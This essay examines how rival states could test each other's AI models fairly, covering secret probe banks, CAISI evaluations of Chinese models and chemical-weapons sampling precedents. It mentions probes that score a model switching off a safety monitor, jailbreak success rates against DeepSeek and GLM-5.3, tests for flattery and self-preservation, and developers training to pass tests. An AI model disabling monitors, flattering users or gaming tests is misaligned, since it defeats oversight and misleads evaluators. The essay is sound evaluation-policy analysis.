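# Neutral custodians and jointly written test panels for AI testing between states

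## Why states distrust a secret test written by a rival

Governments and companies test advanced AI models by giving them questions, tasks and staged situations and scoring the responses. Each item, together with its scoring rule, is called a probe. One probe might be a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen, with any usable instruction scored as a failure. Another might be a routine office task during which the model has access to the controls of a safety monitor, with switching the monitor off scored as a failure. States care how models built abroad do on such probes because a model that helps with cyberattacks can do harm far outside the country where it was built.

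Suppose that a verifying state, A, writes 100 secret probes and runs them on a model from a company in the tested state, B. The model fails 20. State A announces the result and asks for the model's withdrawal. State B replies that the probes were rigged, but it has never seen them, so it cannot support the charge. State A can answer the charge only by showing the probes, which it could not then use again. Other governments have only the failure count and the statements of two states that would probably say the same things whether or not the test was fair.

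### Why the verifying state keeps its probes secret

A developer who knows the test's 100 questions can train a model to pass them, either by adding the questions and their approved answers to the training data or by rewarding the model for refusing exactly those requests. The model's behaviour on other requests may hardly change, so it can score zero failures on the test and still fail one in five of the requests its developer has not seen. This can also happen by accident, because questions that circulate online can end up in training data. A developer who knows only the topics and style of a test can write thousands of similar questions and train on those.

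Test questions also reveal something about the state that wrote them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets up a benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models. The benchmark is classified because public thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. Nuclear weapons raise the same problem, since a good question about building a weapon contains some knowledge of how to build it. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for proliferation risk in a Top Secret environment.

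So state A has decent reasons for secrecy, but they don't reassure state B. Judging whether a probe is fair requires its text, because someone has to read the wording, check the answer that the scoring rule treats as correct, and ask whether a careful model could have passed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, uses the phrase "transparency-security tradeoff" for the problem that a state may refuse verification because it fears for the security of its own systems. The board is mostly concerned with the tested side's secrets. A secret test adds the tester's secrets, which state A wants to protect and state B wants to inspect.

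### Four fears

State B may fear that the content of the probes is biased. Suppose a model fails 20 of 100 probes, and 12 of those failures came from probes about a territorial dispute, where the model gave state B's official position and the scoring rule counted that as disinformation. Without those 12 probes, the failure rate drops from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent (8 of 88). The two states could disagree about whether the 12 probes belonged in a safety test, and an observer who sees only the total could not judge who is right.

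Biased scoring can make a test unfair even when its questions are fair. If a model explains in general terms how a disease spreads, a strict scorer might decide that it helped an attacker, while a lenient scorer might treat the same answer as textbook material. State B has some reason to worry if the scoring rule leaves room for judgement and the scorer knows which country the model comes from.

State A can mislead by publishing selectively, even if every probe and every mark is fair. Suppose it tests the model in ten areas, with 100 probes in each, and the model's true failure rate is 12 per cent in every area. Chance alone will push the worst of the ten results to about 17 failures. State A can publish only that result and stay silent about how its own companies' models did. Publication is a political decision even in states with capable testers. The main US testing body is the Center for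 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI safety institute, meaning a government body that tests advanced models. According to Asia Society, administration officials reportedly directed it in June 2026 to pause publishing its evaluation reports while the government put the new executive order into effect. The pause may have had nothing to do with China, but it shows that the people who run a test may not be the ones who decide which results are published.

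The last fear is that a rival wants a test result to justify a sanction or ban it has already decided on. Governments already voice this fear openly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as thinly veiled criticism of US export controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports China's accusation that the United States is trying to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. It also quotes the state-run Global Times, which called an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "Cold War playbook". The essay had called for slowing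 AI development on safety grounds while keeping the chip restrictions on China. A government that sees safety proposals this way will see a result of 20 failures out of 100 as an excuse for the next restriction.

On the public record, the suspicion is partly reasonable. Asia Society, an American organisation, calls US assessments of Chinese companies' models "sometimes politicized". It also recounts how the US government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's model Fable 5, arguing that adversaries might "jailbreak" it (get round its safeguards). The model was American and the worry may have been sound, but the case shows that a finding about a model's weakness can quickly lead to a restriction on trade.

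Washington's distrust of Beijing is just as strong. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation is unlikely to trust those firms not to exploit any test questions they obtain.

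### Where each fear enters a test

A test of this kind has six steps: writing, custody, selection, running, scoring and verdict. In the example, state A carries out all six.

Experts draft the probes and scoring rules during the writing stage. Biased content enters here, along with much of the biased scoring, because an honest scorer who follows a slanted rule will still give slanted marks.

Custody is the period between writing and use, when someone stores the secret probes from which each test is drawn (the probe bank). State B again worries about content, because state A could quietly replace probes after learning where the model is weak, or pass them to its own companies so that their models look better by comparison. State A worries that the probes will leak to state B.

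Whoever selects a test from the bank can bias the result even if every probe in the bank is fair. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 fair probes, of which the model would fail 50. A random draw of 100 gives about 5 failures, and very rarely more than a dozen. But someone who knows which 50 the model fails can pick 20 of those and 80 others, and report a failure rate of 20 per cent instead of 5. State A can easily learn which probes the model fails if it can download the model and run the whole bank in private beforehand, and many Chinese developers release their models openly.

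At the running step, the model receives the probes, and the results depend heavily on the conditions, including the language, the tools the model may use, whether its usual safeguards are on, and the number of attempts. A model that fails a probe 2 per cent of the time will fail it at least once in ten independent attempts about 18 per cent of the time. If state A counts any failure in ten attempts without reporting that it did so, the effect is much the same as biased scoring. Repeated runs also let state A choose which results to publish. State A, in turn, fears that state B will hand over a more cautious version of the model than the one it uses.

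The fear of biased marking applies most directly to scoring. At the verdict, someone draws a conclusion from the marks and decides what to release. This is the step where a rival could publish results selectively or use them as a pretext. However, a state that wants a pretext has made up its mind before anyone writes a probe, and may distort each earlier step to get the result it wants.

### Three institutional answers and the difficulty they share

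The obvious remedy is to take some of the steps away from state A. Under neutral custody, a custodian that neither state controls holds the probe bank, releases probes for each test and keeps the record. This deals with custody and selection, and it makes selective publication harder because a complete record exists outside state A. Under joint authorship, an authoring panel with experts from more than one country writes and approves the probes and can strike those it finds unfair. This deals with content and the scoring rules. Adjudication gives someone the authority to rule on state B's complaint after the test, so the dispute does not end with two governments contradicting each other.

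None of the three removes the fear that a test will be used as a pretext for a ban. A state that wants to impose a ban can do so without any test. But an outside record or ruling could plausibly deny such a ban the appearance of neutral support, which has some value if other states must decide whether to join in.

Each remedy also needs somebody whom both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites the difficulty of finding such a third party as a reason to consider verification built into hardware. In one option it describes, one side supplies a private model and the other a private evaluation set, and code that both can inspect runs the test and reveals only the final results. The board warns that this form of sealed computing is unlikely to keep the inputs confidential against everything a state can do. Even if it did, state B would know that the agreed program ran on state A's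 probes but would have learned nothing about whether the probes were fair.

The harder problem is that reviewing a probe for fairness exposes it. A custodian that vouches for its probes must have staff who read them. If the panel that writes the probes includes members from state B, those members will know the probes. An adjudicator has to read a disputed probe, and state B's lawyers will want to read it too, since they can hardly argue about a probe they haven't seen.

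The states could limit state B's access to the probes in several ways, but each has a drawback. State B could review the probes after the test instead of before. Each test would then use up 100 probes, so a bank of 1,000 would last for ten tests, and state B could object only after a damaging result. Later disclosure also wouldn't work for probes that contain weapons knowledge, which state A will want to protect for decades. Alternatively, state B could read a random sample. But if one probe in ten is biased, a sample of 20 has about a 12 per cent chance of containing no biased probes, and those 20 can't be reused whatever the review finds. Reviewers from a third country would keep the text from both rivals, provided that both trust the reviewers' judgement and discretion. Reviewers from state B who swear to keep silent would satisfy state B, but state A would then depend on the promise of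 a rival's nationals, who return home after the review.

The problem would shrink somewhat if the two states first agreed on the purpose of the test. If they agree to check, for instance, that a model will not give instructions for making certain listed chemicals, then a probe about a territorial dispute is out of bounds and no one needs to argue about its politics. Someone still has to read the test bank to check for such probes.

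### Where diplomacy stands

No interstate AI testing regime exists between the United States and China or between any other rival AI powers. The US-China dialogue on AI is recent. Officials of the two countries met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society notes that this channel did not survive the change of US administration. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent then told reporters that an AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After the summit between presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping later that week, both sides said they would set up a channel for such notifications and hold an AI-specific dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree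 to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Incident notification requires much less of the two governments than testing would. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides don't need to have strategic trust in each other first. They only need to admit that both are vulnerable. Each government chooses what to report, and neither examines the other's models. Much was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or which incidents would count.

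Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that item. Comparing methods is also very different from letting a rival apply them to one's own models. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, the AI result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models and the need for American laboratories to keep their lead.

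Lack of political will may not be the only obstacle. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who know how to test models work outside the agencies with authority, which lack that skill. CAISI cannot license or block a model, and its arrangements with the leading American companies are voluntary. Beijing has not clearly empowered anyone to evaluate frontier risks. Even if the two governments agreed to test each other's models, it is unclear which offices would sign the protocol.

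On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways of verifying them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The researchers do not present any of this as ready for use. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

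## Tests that rivals already run on each other's models

The US government already runs tests much like state A's. Since 2025, CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese companies' models, using both public and secret probes. It doesn't need the companies' consent because leading Chinese developers usually release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run the model.

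### What CAISI tested and found

The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (sets of probes with a common score). Some were public, and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was wider on safety. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

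CAISI also counted how often each model repeated "inaccurate and misleading" narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many from DeepSeek's models as from the American ones. It later gave an expanded version of this test to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and reported in December 2025 that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7 per cent in English. These probes resemble the imagined ones about a territorial dispute. CAISI had to decide what counted as a party talking point, and Chinese officials would hardly accept an American agency as the judge of that, even if most of its decisions were sound.

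CAISI does at least report this score separately from its capability scores. On the capability benchmarks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics competition (93.1 per cent against 91.8) but much lower on Cybench, a cyber benchmark (40 per cent against 73.5).

Secret probes mattered most in the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI published on 1 May 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains to compare the model with American ones, the strongest of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their probes were not public. CAISI wrote one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. The other comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps the probes private but may have exposed them to a few outside parties.

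| Benchmark | Domain | Probes | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Held out | 78% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | Public | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Public | 96% | 90% |
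| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% |

CAISI combines the results into one score per model, using a statistical method from exam research. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, each give or take 28. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given probe, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 12.5. If DeepSeek solves a probe half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58 per cent of the time. Most of the benchmark averages are closer than this because they include probes that both models find easy and probes that both find nearly hopeless. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier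 by about eight months.

### Two readings of the gap

DeepSeek was only 6 points behind on GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions are public, but 34 points behind on PortBench. PortBench may be more accurate, because DeepSeek could not have trained on its probes. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek's own figures fits this. V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but level with an eight-month-old American model on CAISI's benchmarks.

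A Chinese reader could object that much of the gap comes from tests that nobody in China can inspect or rerun, some of them written by an agency of the rival government. If PortBench happened to favour programs or languages that American developers train on heavily, DeepSeek could not find out.

CAISI's figures narrow the question without settling it. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek by 6 points on GPQA-Diamond and 34 on PortBench, but those figures exaggerate the contrast, because a model that scores 96 per cent on GPQA-Diamond has almost no room to pull further ahead. Measured by the odds of success, its lead was about 2.7 times on GPQA-Diamond and 4.5 times on PortBench. PortBench's secrecy may not explain the difference. The widest gap of all, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public collection of hacking challenges, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only part of the set. DeepSeek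 may be weaker at some kinds of work. PortBench also doesn't favour every American model, since OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 41 per cent on it, slightly less than DeepSeek.

The two sides are also closer than CAISI's comparison suggests. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, senior fellow Chris McGuire quotes DeepSeek's concession in its technical paper that V4 is "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer, but the difference is not large enough to imply that either side is cheating.

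### How far CAISI's safeguards go

CAISI says it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. It also publishes findings favourable to Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one, but it later found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, reports that publicly available attacks never hijacked the model.

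CAISI's account of the V4 Pro evaluation doesn't cite a list of benchmarks published beforehand, so outsiders still have to take the advance commitment on trust. Publishing a list would give away little, since a benchmark's name doesn't reveal its probes. The set of benchmarks also changes between evaluations. By July 2026, the results for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, and a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench had been added. There may be good reasons for these changes, but a suspicious government would want to hear them.

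Reproducing a score on multiple-choice science questions also proves little about long tasks in which a model has to use tools. Tests of such tasks can go badly wrong, as Japan's AI safety institute found when it tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the test. The institute used ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to write working attack code for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor's 2.80. According to the logs, it had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. After staff changed three settings that control how the test software handles a model's reasoning, the average rose to 8.34, well above the 5.22 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

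The fault was accidental. The institute looked for it because the first score was so odd, and it could compare the corrected score with those reported by others because the benchmark is public. Z.ai had reported about 8.70, and CAISI about 9.8, counting the best of three attempts. If the probes had been secret and the error had removed only a fifth of the model's score instead of nearly all of it, Z.ai would probably never have known about it. The same fault is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's PortBench result, since CAISI says it followed the developer's advice on preserving the model's reasoning, but a different fault might.

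Limits on effort also matter. In its tests of V4 Pro, CAISI gave the models equal budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 used more tokens than the other two models to reach the first stage of an attack, yet it cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 on average ($3.70 against $7.26). It isn't obvious whether a token limit, which disadvantages wordy but cheap models, is fairer than a dollar limit, which disadvantages expensive ones.

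CAISI's comparison of safeguards is easier to criticise. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, it tested the American models as the public gets them, including any filters the companies add. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, as someone who had downloaded the weights would use them. CAISI discloses this and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The method makes sense for learning what a criminal could do with the weights, but it is a poor way to compare how carefully two companies protect their customers.

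The secret probes are also exposed unequally. CAISI runs the Chinese models on servers it controls, so their developers never see the probes, but it reaches the American models through cloud services, so those probes pass through systems it does not run. There is no sign that any American company has kept them, though a Chinese developer could fairly ask whether one has.

### From test results to restrictions

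Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, presented the DeepSeek results of 2025 as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's mandate uses similar language. The agency has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. State B could easily doubt the neutrality of such a tester, whatever the quality of its work.

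In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department proposes that the government test Chinese models, use the results to develop standards for trustworthy AI, and then rely on both the results and the standards as evidence for government action. One option is a Commerce Department programme that could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. The test results would help determine which models, developers and uses the restrictions cover.

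The writer does not propose inventing findings, warns that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary, and would apply the standards to American models too. But the writer already expects that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them, and separately wants Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers through export controls and sanctions, which would not depend on any test. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the tests would be a pretext for restrictions already decided on. This is one person's proposal, not US policy, but a government deciding whether to cooperate with a test will also consider what influential people in the other capital hope to do with the results.

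According to the same writer, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leadership could not reach a decision. State B would have had trouble telling this indecision from deliberate selective publication.

Neither Beijing nor the tested companies appear to have answered the evaluations in any detail. China's best-known complaints concern the American accusation of September 2026 that its firms copied US models, a practice known as distillation. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed those firms "under the pretext of countering distillation", according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times. Although the ministry was answering the copying charge rather than CAISI's scores, its wording suggests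 how it might receive a test result that came with a ban.

It is also unclear whether an American tester would want to bias a Chinese model's scores down or up. Low scores make the product look inferior, while high scores on hacking make it look dangerous. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek lagged behind, and in September 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published its own test of GLM-5.3 twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The high cyber scores count against the view that CAISI marks Chinese models down to protect American sales. But no set of scores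 will persuade someone who thinks Washington is collecting grounds for restrictions, because that view can explain both high and low scores.

### What an allied tester adds

CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they published their results a week after the model's release on 16 July 2026. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker take over the target. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 probes. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole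 attack in one of ten attempts.

Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post that the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese models. Two Western governments had just reported that a Chinese model was well behind, so it is hard to accuse them of exaggerating the threat. But the evidence was thin, because Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone and the published comparison does not name the American models in the leading group.

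The institutes also ran only some of their cyber tests, and said this was because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and UK AISI planned to run its narrower cyber tasks once Moonshot did. Sending secret tests to a model on someone else's servers shows them to whoever runs those servers, which may be why the institutes held some back.

A second government can catch mistakes in how tests are run and scored. It also makes an unwelcome result harder to suppress, since both governments have a copy. It is less of a check on the probes themselves if both governments use the same ones, and both could miss some mistakes. For example, CAISI runs its long tasks with Inspect, a software package from the British institute, so a flaw in Inspect could distort both sets of results in the same way.

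The ally contributes more when it brings its own probes. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) cites the institute's July estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers general ability, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but two testers with partly different probes found lags of roughly similar size. UK AISI also tested a claim Moonshot made in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But on three new simulated networks, the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

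None of this makes Britain neutral in China's eyes. The Just Security writer wants more joint assessments among allies partly because these would make restrictions "much harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism". They may persuade third countries, but Beijing may see only two allies agreeing with each other. Britain also depends on the goodwill of American companies to test their closed models before release. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for such a test.

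### Testing each other by agreement

In the summer of 2025, the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results. The aim was to find problems that each company's own tests may have missed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to support misuse, among other things.

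Neither company was neutral, and no outside body held the probes. The prospect of receiving the same treatment could keep such an exchange fair. A company that writes slanted probes can expect slanted ones in return, and one that publishes only its rival's failures invites the rival to do the same. This requires that each side can test the other properly, cares about its own results, and expects further rounds. The threat of retaliation doesn't prevent leniency, though. Two companies that want good publicity could test each other leniently, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Rival governments would be less tempted to do that.

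The exchange between the companies also depended on goodwill, which was already strained. SQ Magazine noted that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued that cross-company testing was becoming more important as AI grew more consequential, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But by March 2026, the two companies were openly hostile, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

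An equal exchange between the United States and China would be harder to arrange. American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers can use the strongest American ones only if the companies and the US government allow it, as the bar on foreign users of Fable 5 showed. Beijing would also have to authorize an agency to run tests. For now, China could not easily answer an unfair American test with an equally thorough one. It could retaliate through trade, but that wouldn't show whether the American test was fair.

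The two governments could in principle correct this by giving each other's testers access to comparable models under the same conditions. Each would then have something to lose from a biased test. But neither could read the probes used on its own model, and if both models did badly, each government could say that the other's test was rigged.

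## Custody by a treaty organisation and its reference laboratories

Two governments that cannot read each other's probes could hand them to an organisation to which both belong. Nobody has done this for AI, but chemical disarmament offers a precedent nearly thirty years old. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Its inspectors can have samples analysed by designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has approved after blind tests. Several belong to rival states.

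### How a chemical sample travels

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* outlines the process, and the OPCW's own procedures supply the details. States drafting an AI treaty would also have to decide which safeguards to put in the treaty and which to leave to the custodian.

| Step | What happens | Does the Annex require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Staff of the inspected site take the sample while inspectors watch | Yes, though inspectors may take it themselves if the site agrees in advance |
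| Splitting | Inspectors divide the sample into eight portions and give the inspected state one | Partly: the state may keep a portion, but the Annex sets no number |
| Sealing | Inspectors close the container with tamper-evident seals | Not by name: the OPCW's Director-General must protect the sample's security and integrity |
| Coding | The OPCW's laboratory gives the sample a new code | No |
| Blanks and controls | The laboratory packs lookalike samples with the real one | No |
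| Dispatch | Designated laboratories analyse the sample | Yes, at least two of them |
| Comparison | The OPCW compiles the results and describes the laboratories' methods in its report | Yes |

Most samples need not leave the site, because the Annex calls for analysis there where possible. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, inspectors use two of the eight portions on site and keep five in case they need outside laboratories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, says the inspectors and the host government hold one of those five jointly. In both accounts, the inspected state has its own material to analyse if it disputes the result.

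The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the later steps. A laboratory in Singapore made a mock sample, and the team leader split it into vials and sealed them there. The vials travelled by air and road to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff checked the seals and weights. The staff had meanwhile made lookalike control samples, to which they had added a known chemical, and lookalike blanks, which contained none of the chemicals on the treaty's lists. They packed one control, one blank and one vial of the Singapore sample into each of three containers and sent these to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States.

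All three laboratories found the chemical in the control and reported nothing in the blank, which gave the OPCW some reason to trust their results for the real sample. All three found the same listed chemical in that sample. One laboratory also reported a second chemical, which it had detected only after heavily concentrating the sample. Two careful laboratories can therefore report different results without either being wrong. The OPCW had set a minimum concentration for reporting, between 1 and 10 parts per million.

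The rehearsal also showed some weaknesses. The shipment to California was delayed three days because an airport clearance arrived late. The OPCW had fitted its laboratory with window seals and cameras, and allowed nobody into the sample archive alone. But it concluded that it would also need guards around the clock whenever it stored real samples.

Coding hides the origin of a sample from the people who analyse it. Slides by Atas show the OPCW's laboratory recoding samples from "Country X" before two designated laboratories receive them. The OPCW also does not disclose to the public which laboratories worked on which case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but outsiders can't tell whether a rival of the accused state did the analysis.

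### A secret test that rivals agree to sit

The OPCW's proficiency tests are the closest arrangement between rival states to a secret AI test. The OPCW uses them to decide which laboratories to trust. The tests are blind, so only the organisers know what the samples contain. One laboratory adds chemicals relevant to the treaty to soil, water or some other material. The participants have 15 days to identify the chemicals, and another laboratory marks their reports.

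The preparers deliberately make the task hard. *OPCW Proficiency Test* (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in 2000 in which fuel oil contaminated the soil, and participants had to remove it before they could find the target chemicals. Chemists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California encountered a compound that another laboratory had created to confuse them. It resembled a nerve agent, and they would have failed the test if they had reported it as one.

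Several rules protect participants from a hostile marker. Under its *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), the OPCW replaces the laboratories' names with code numbers before the marker sees any report. Participants must write in English so that their language doesn't identify them. The marking laboratory may not sit the test, but it must analyse the samples itself. Before judging anyone, the OPCW must check that the test was sound, for instance that all participants received equivalent samples. The OPCW has revised the procedure since 1998, but it still discusses the preliminary marks with participants, who then have two weeks to comment.

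In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish laboratory marked the reports, according to OPCW (2026). Both countries are allies of the United States, yet two Chinese laboratories, two Russian ones and an Iranian one took the test. All five earned an A, as did the British and American participants. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* reports that Britain's defence laboratory helped to prepare the samples for the 56th test, on which both Russian laboratories also earned an A. A US Army laboratory marked the 57th, according to OPCW (2025), though no Chinese or Russian laboratory took part.

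The marking is strict about evidence. Participants in the 58th test had to find seven chemicals. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data were not good enough to support any of them. The marking also penalises false reports more heavily than omissions. In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but received an F because it also reported one that was not there. A false report of a nerve agent could have serious diplomatic consequences, so it makes sense to punish this mistake most heavily.

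To count as successful, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, on its last three tests. It must normally take part at least once a year. If a designated laboratory falls short, the OPCW may suspend it or withdraw its status, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) counted 29 designated laboratories in 24 states in March 2026, four of them suspended. It does not name the four, but the only laboratories whose marks fell short of the requirement were one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

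Rivals probably accept these tests partly because the secrecy is brief. After each test, the OPCW publishes the list of chemicals, and a laboratory that doubts its mark can compare the list with its own data. The stakes are also modest, since a laboratory that fails loses work and some prestige, whereas a developer whose model fails a safety test might lose a market.

A custodian of AI probes could not publish them as freely as the OPCW publishes its test chemicals. The OPCW can reuse a chemical because a laboratory that expects it still has to detect it in a dirty sample and prove that it is there. Thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas, appeared in both the 57th and the 58th test. An AI probe loses its value once a developer has seen it, so publishing probes to reassure the people being tested, as the OPCW does, would use up the probe bank.

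### Coded swipes at the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also withholds the origin of its samples from the outside laboratories that measure them. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with small cotton cloths. The dust they collect can contain uranium particles, and the mix of isotopes in a particle shows how enriched the uranium is. The agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, label the cloths with codes and send some to laboratories in member states. Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA also does much of the measuring itself.

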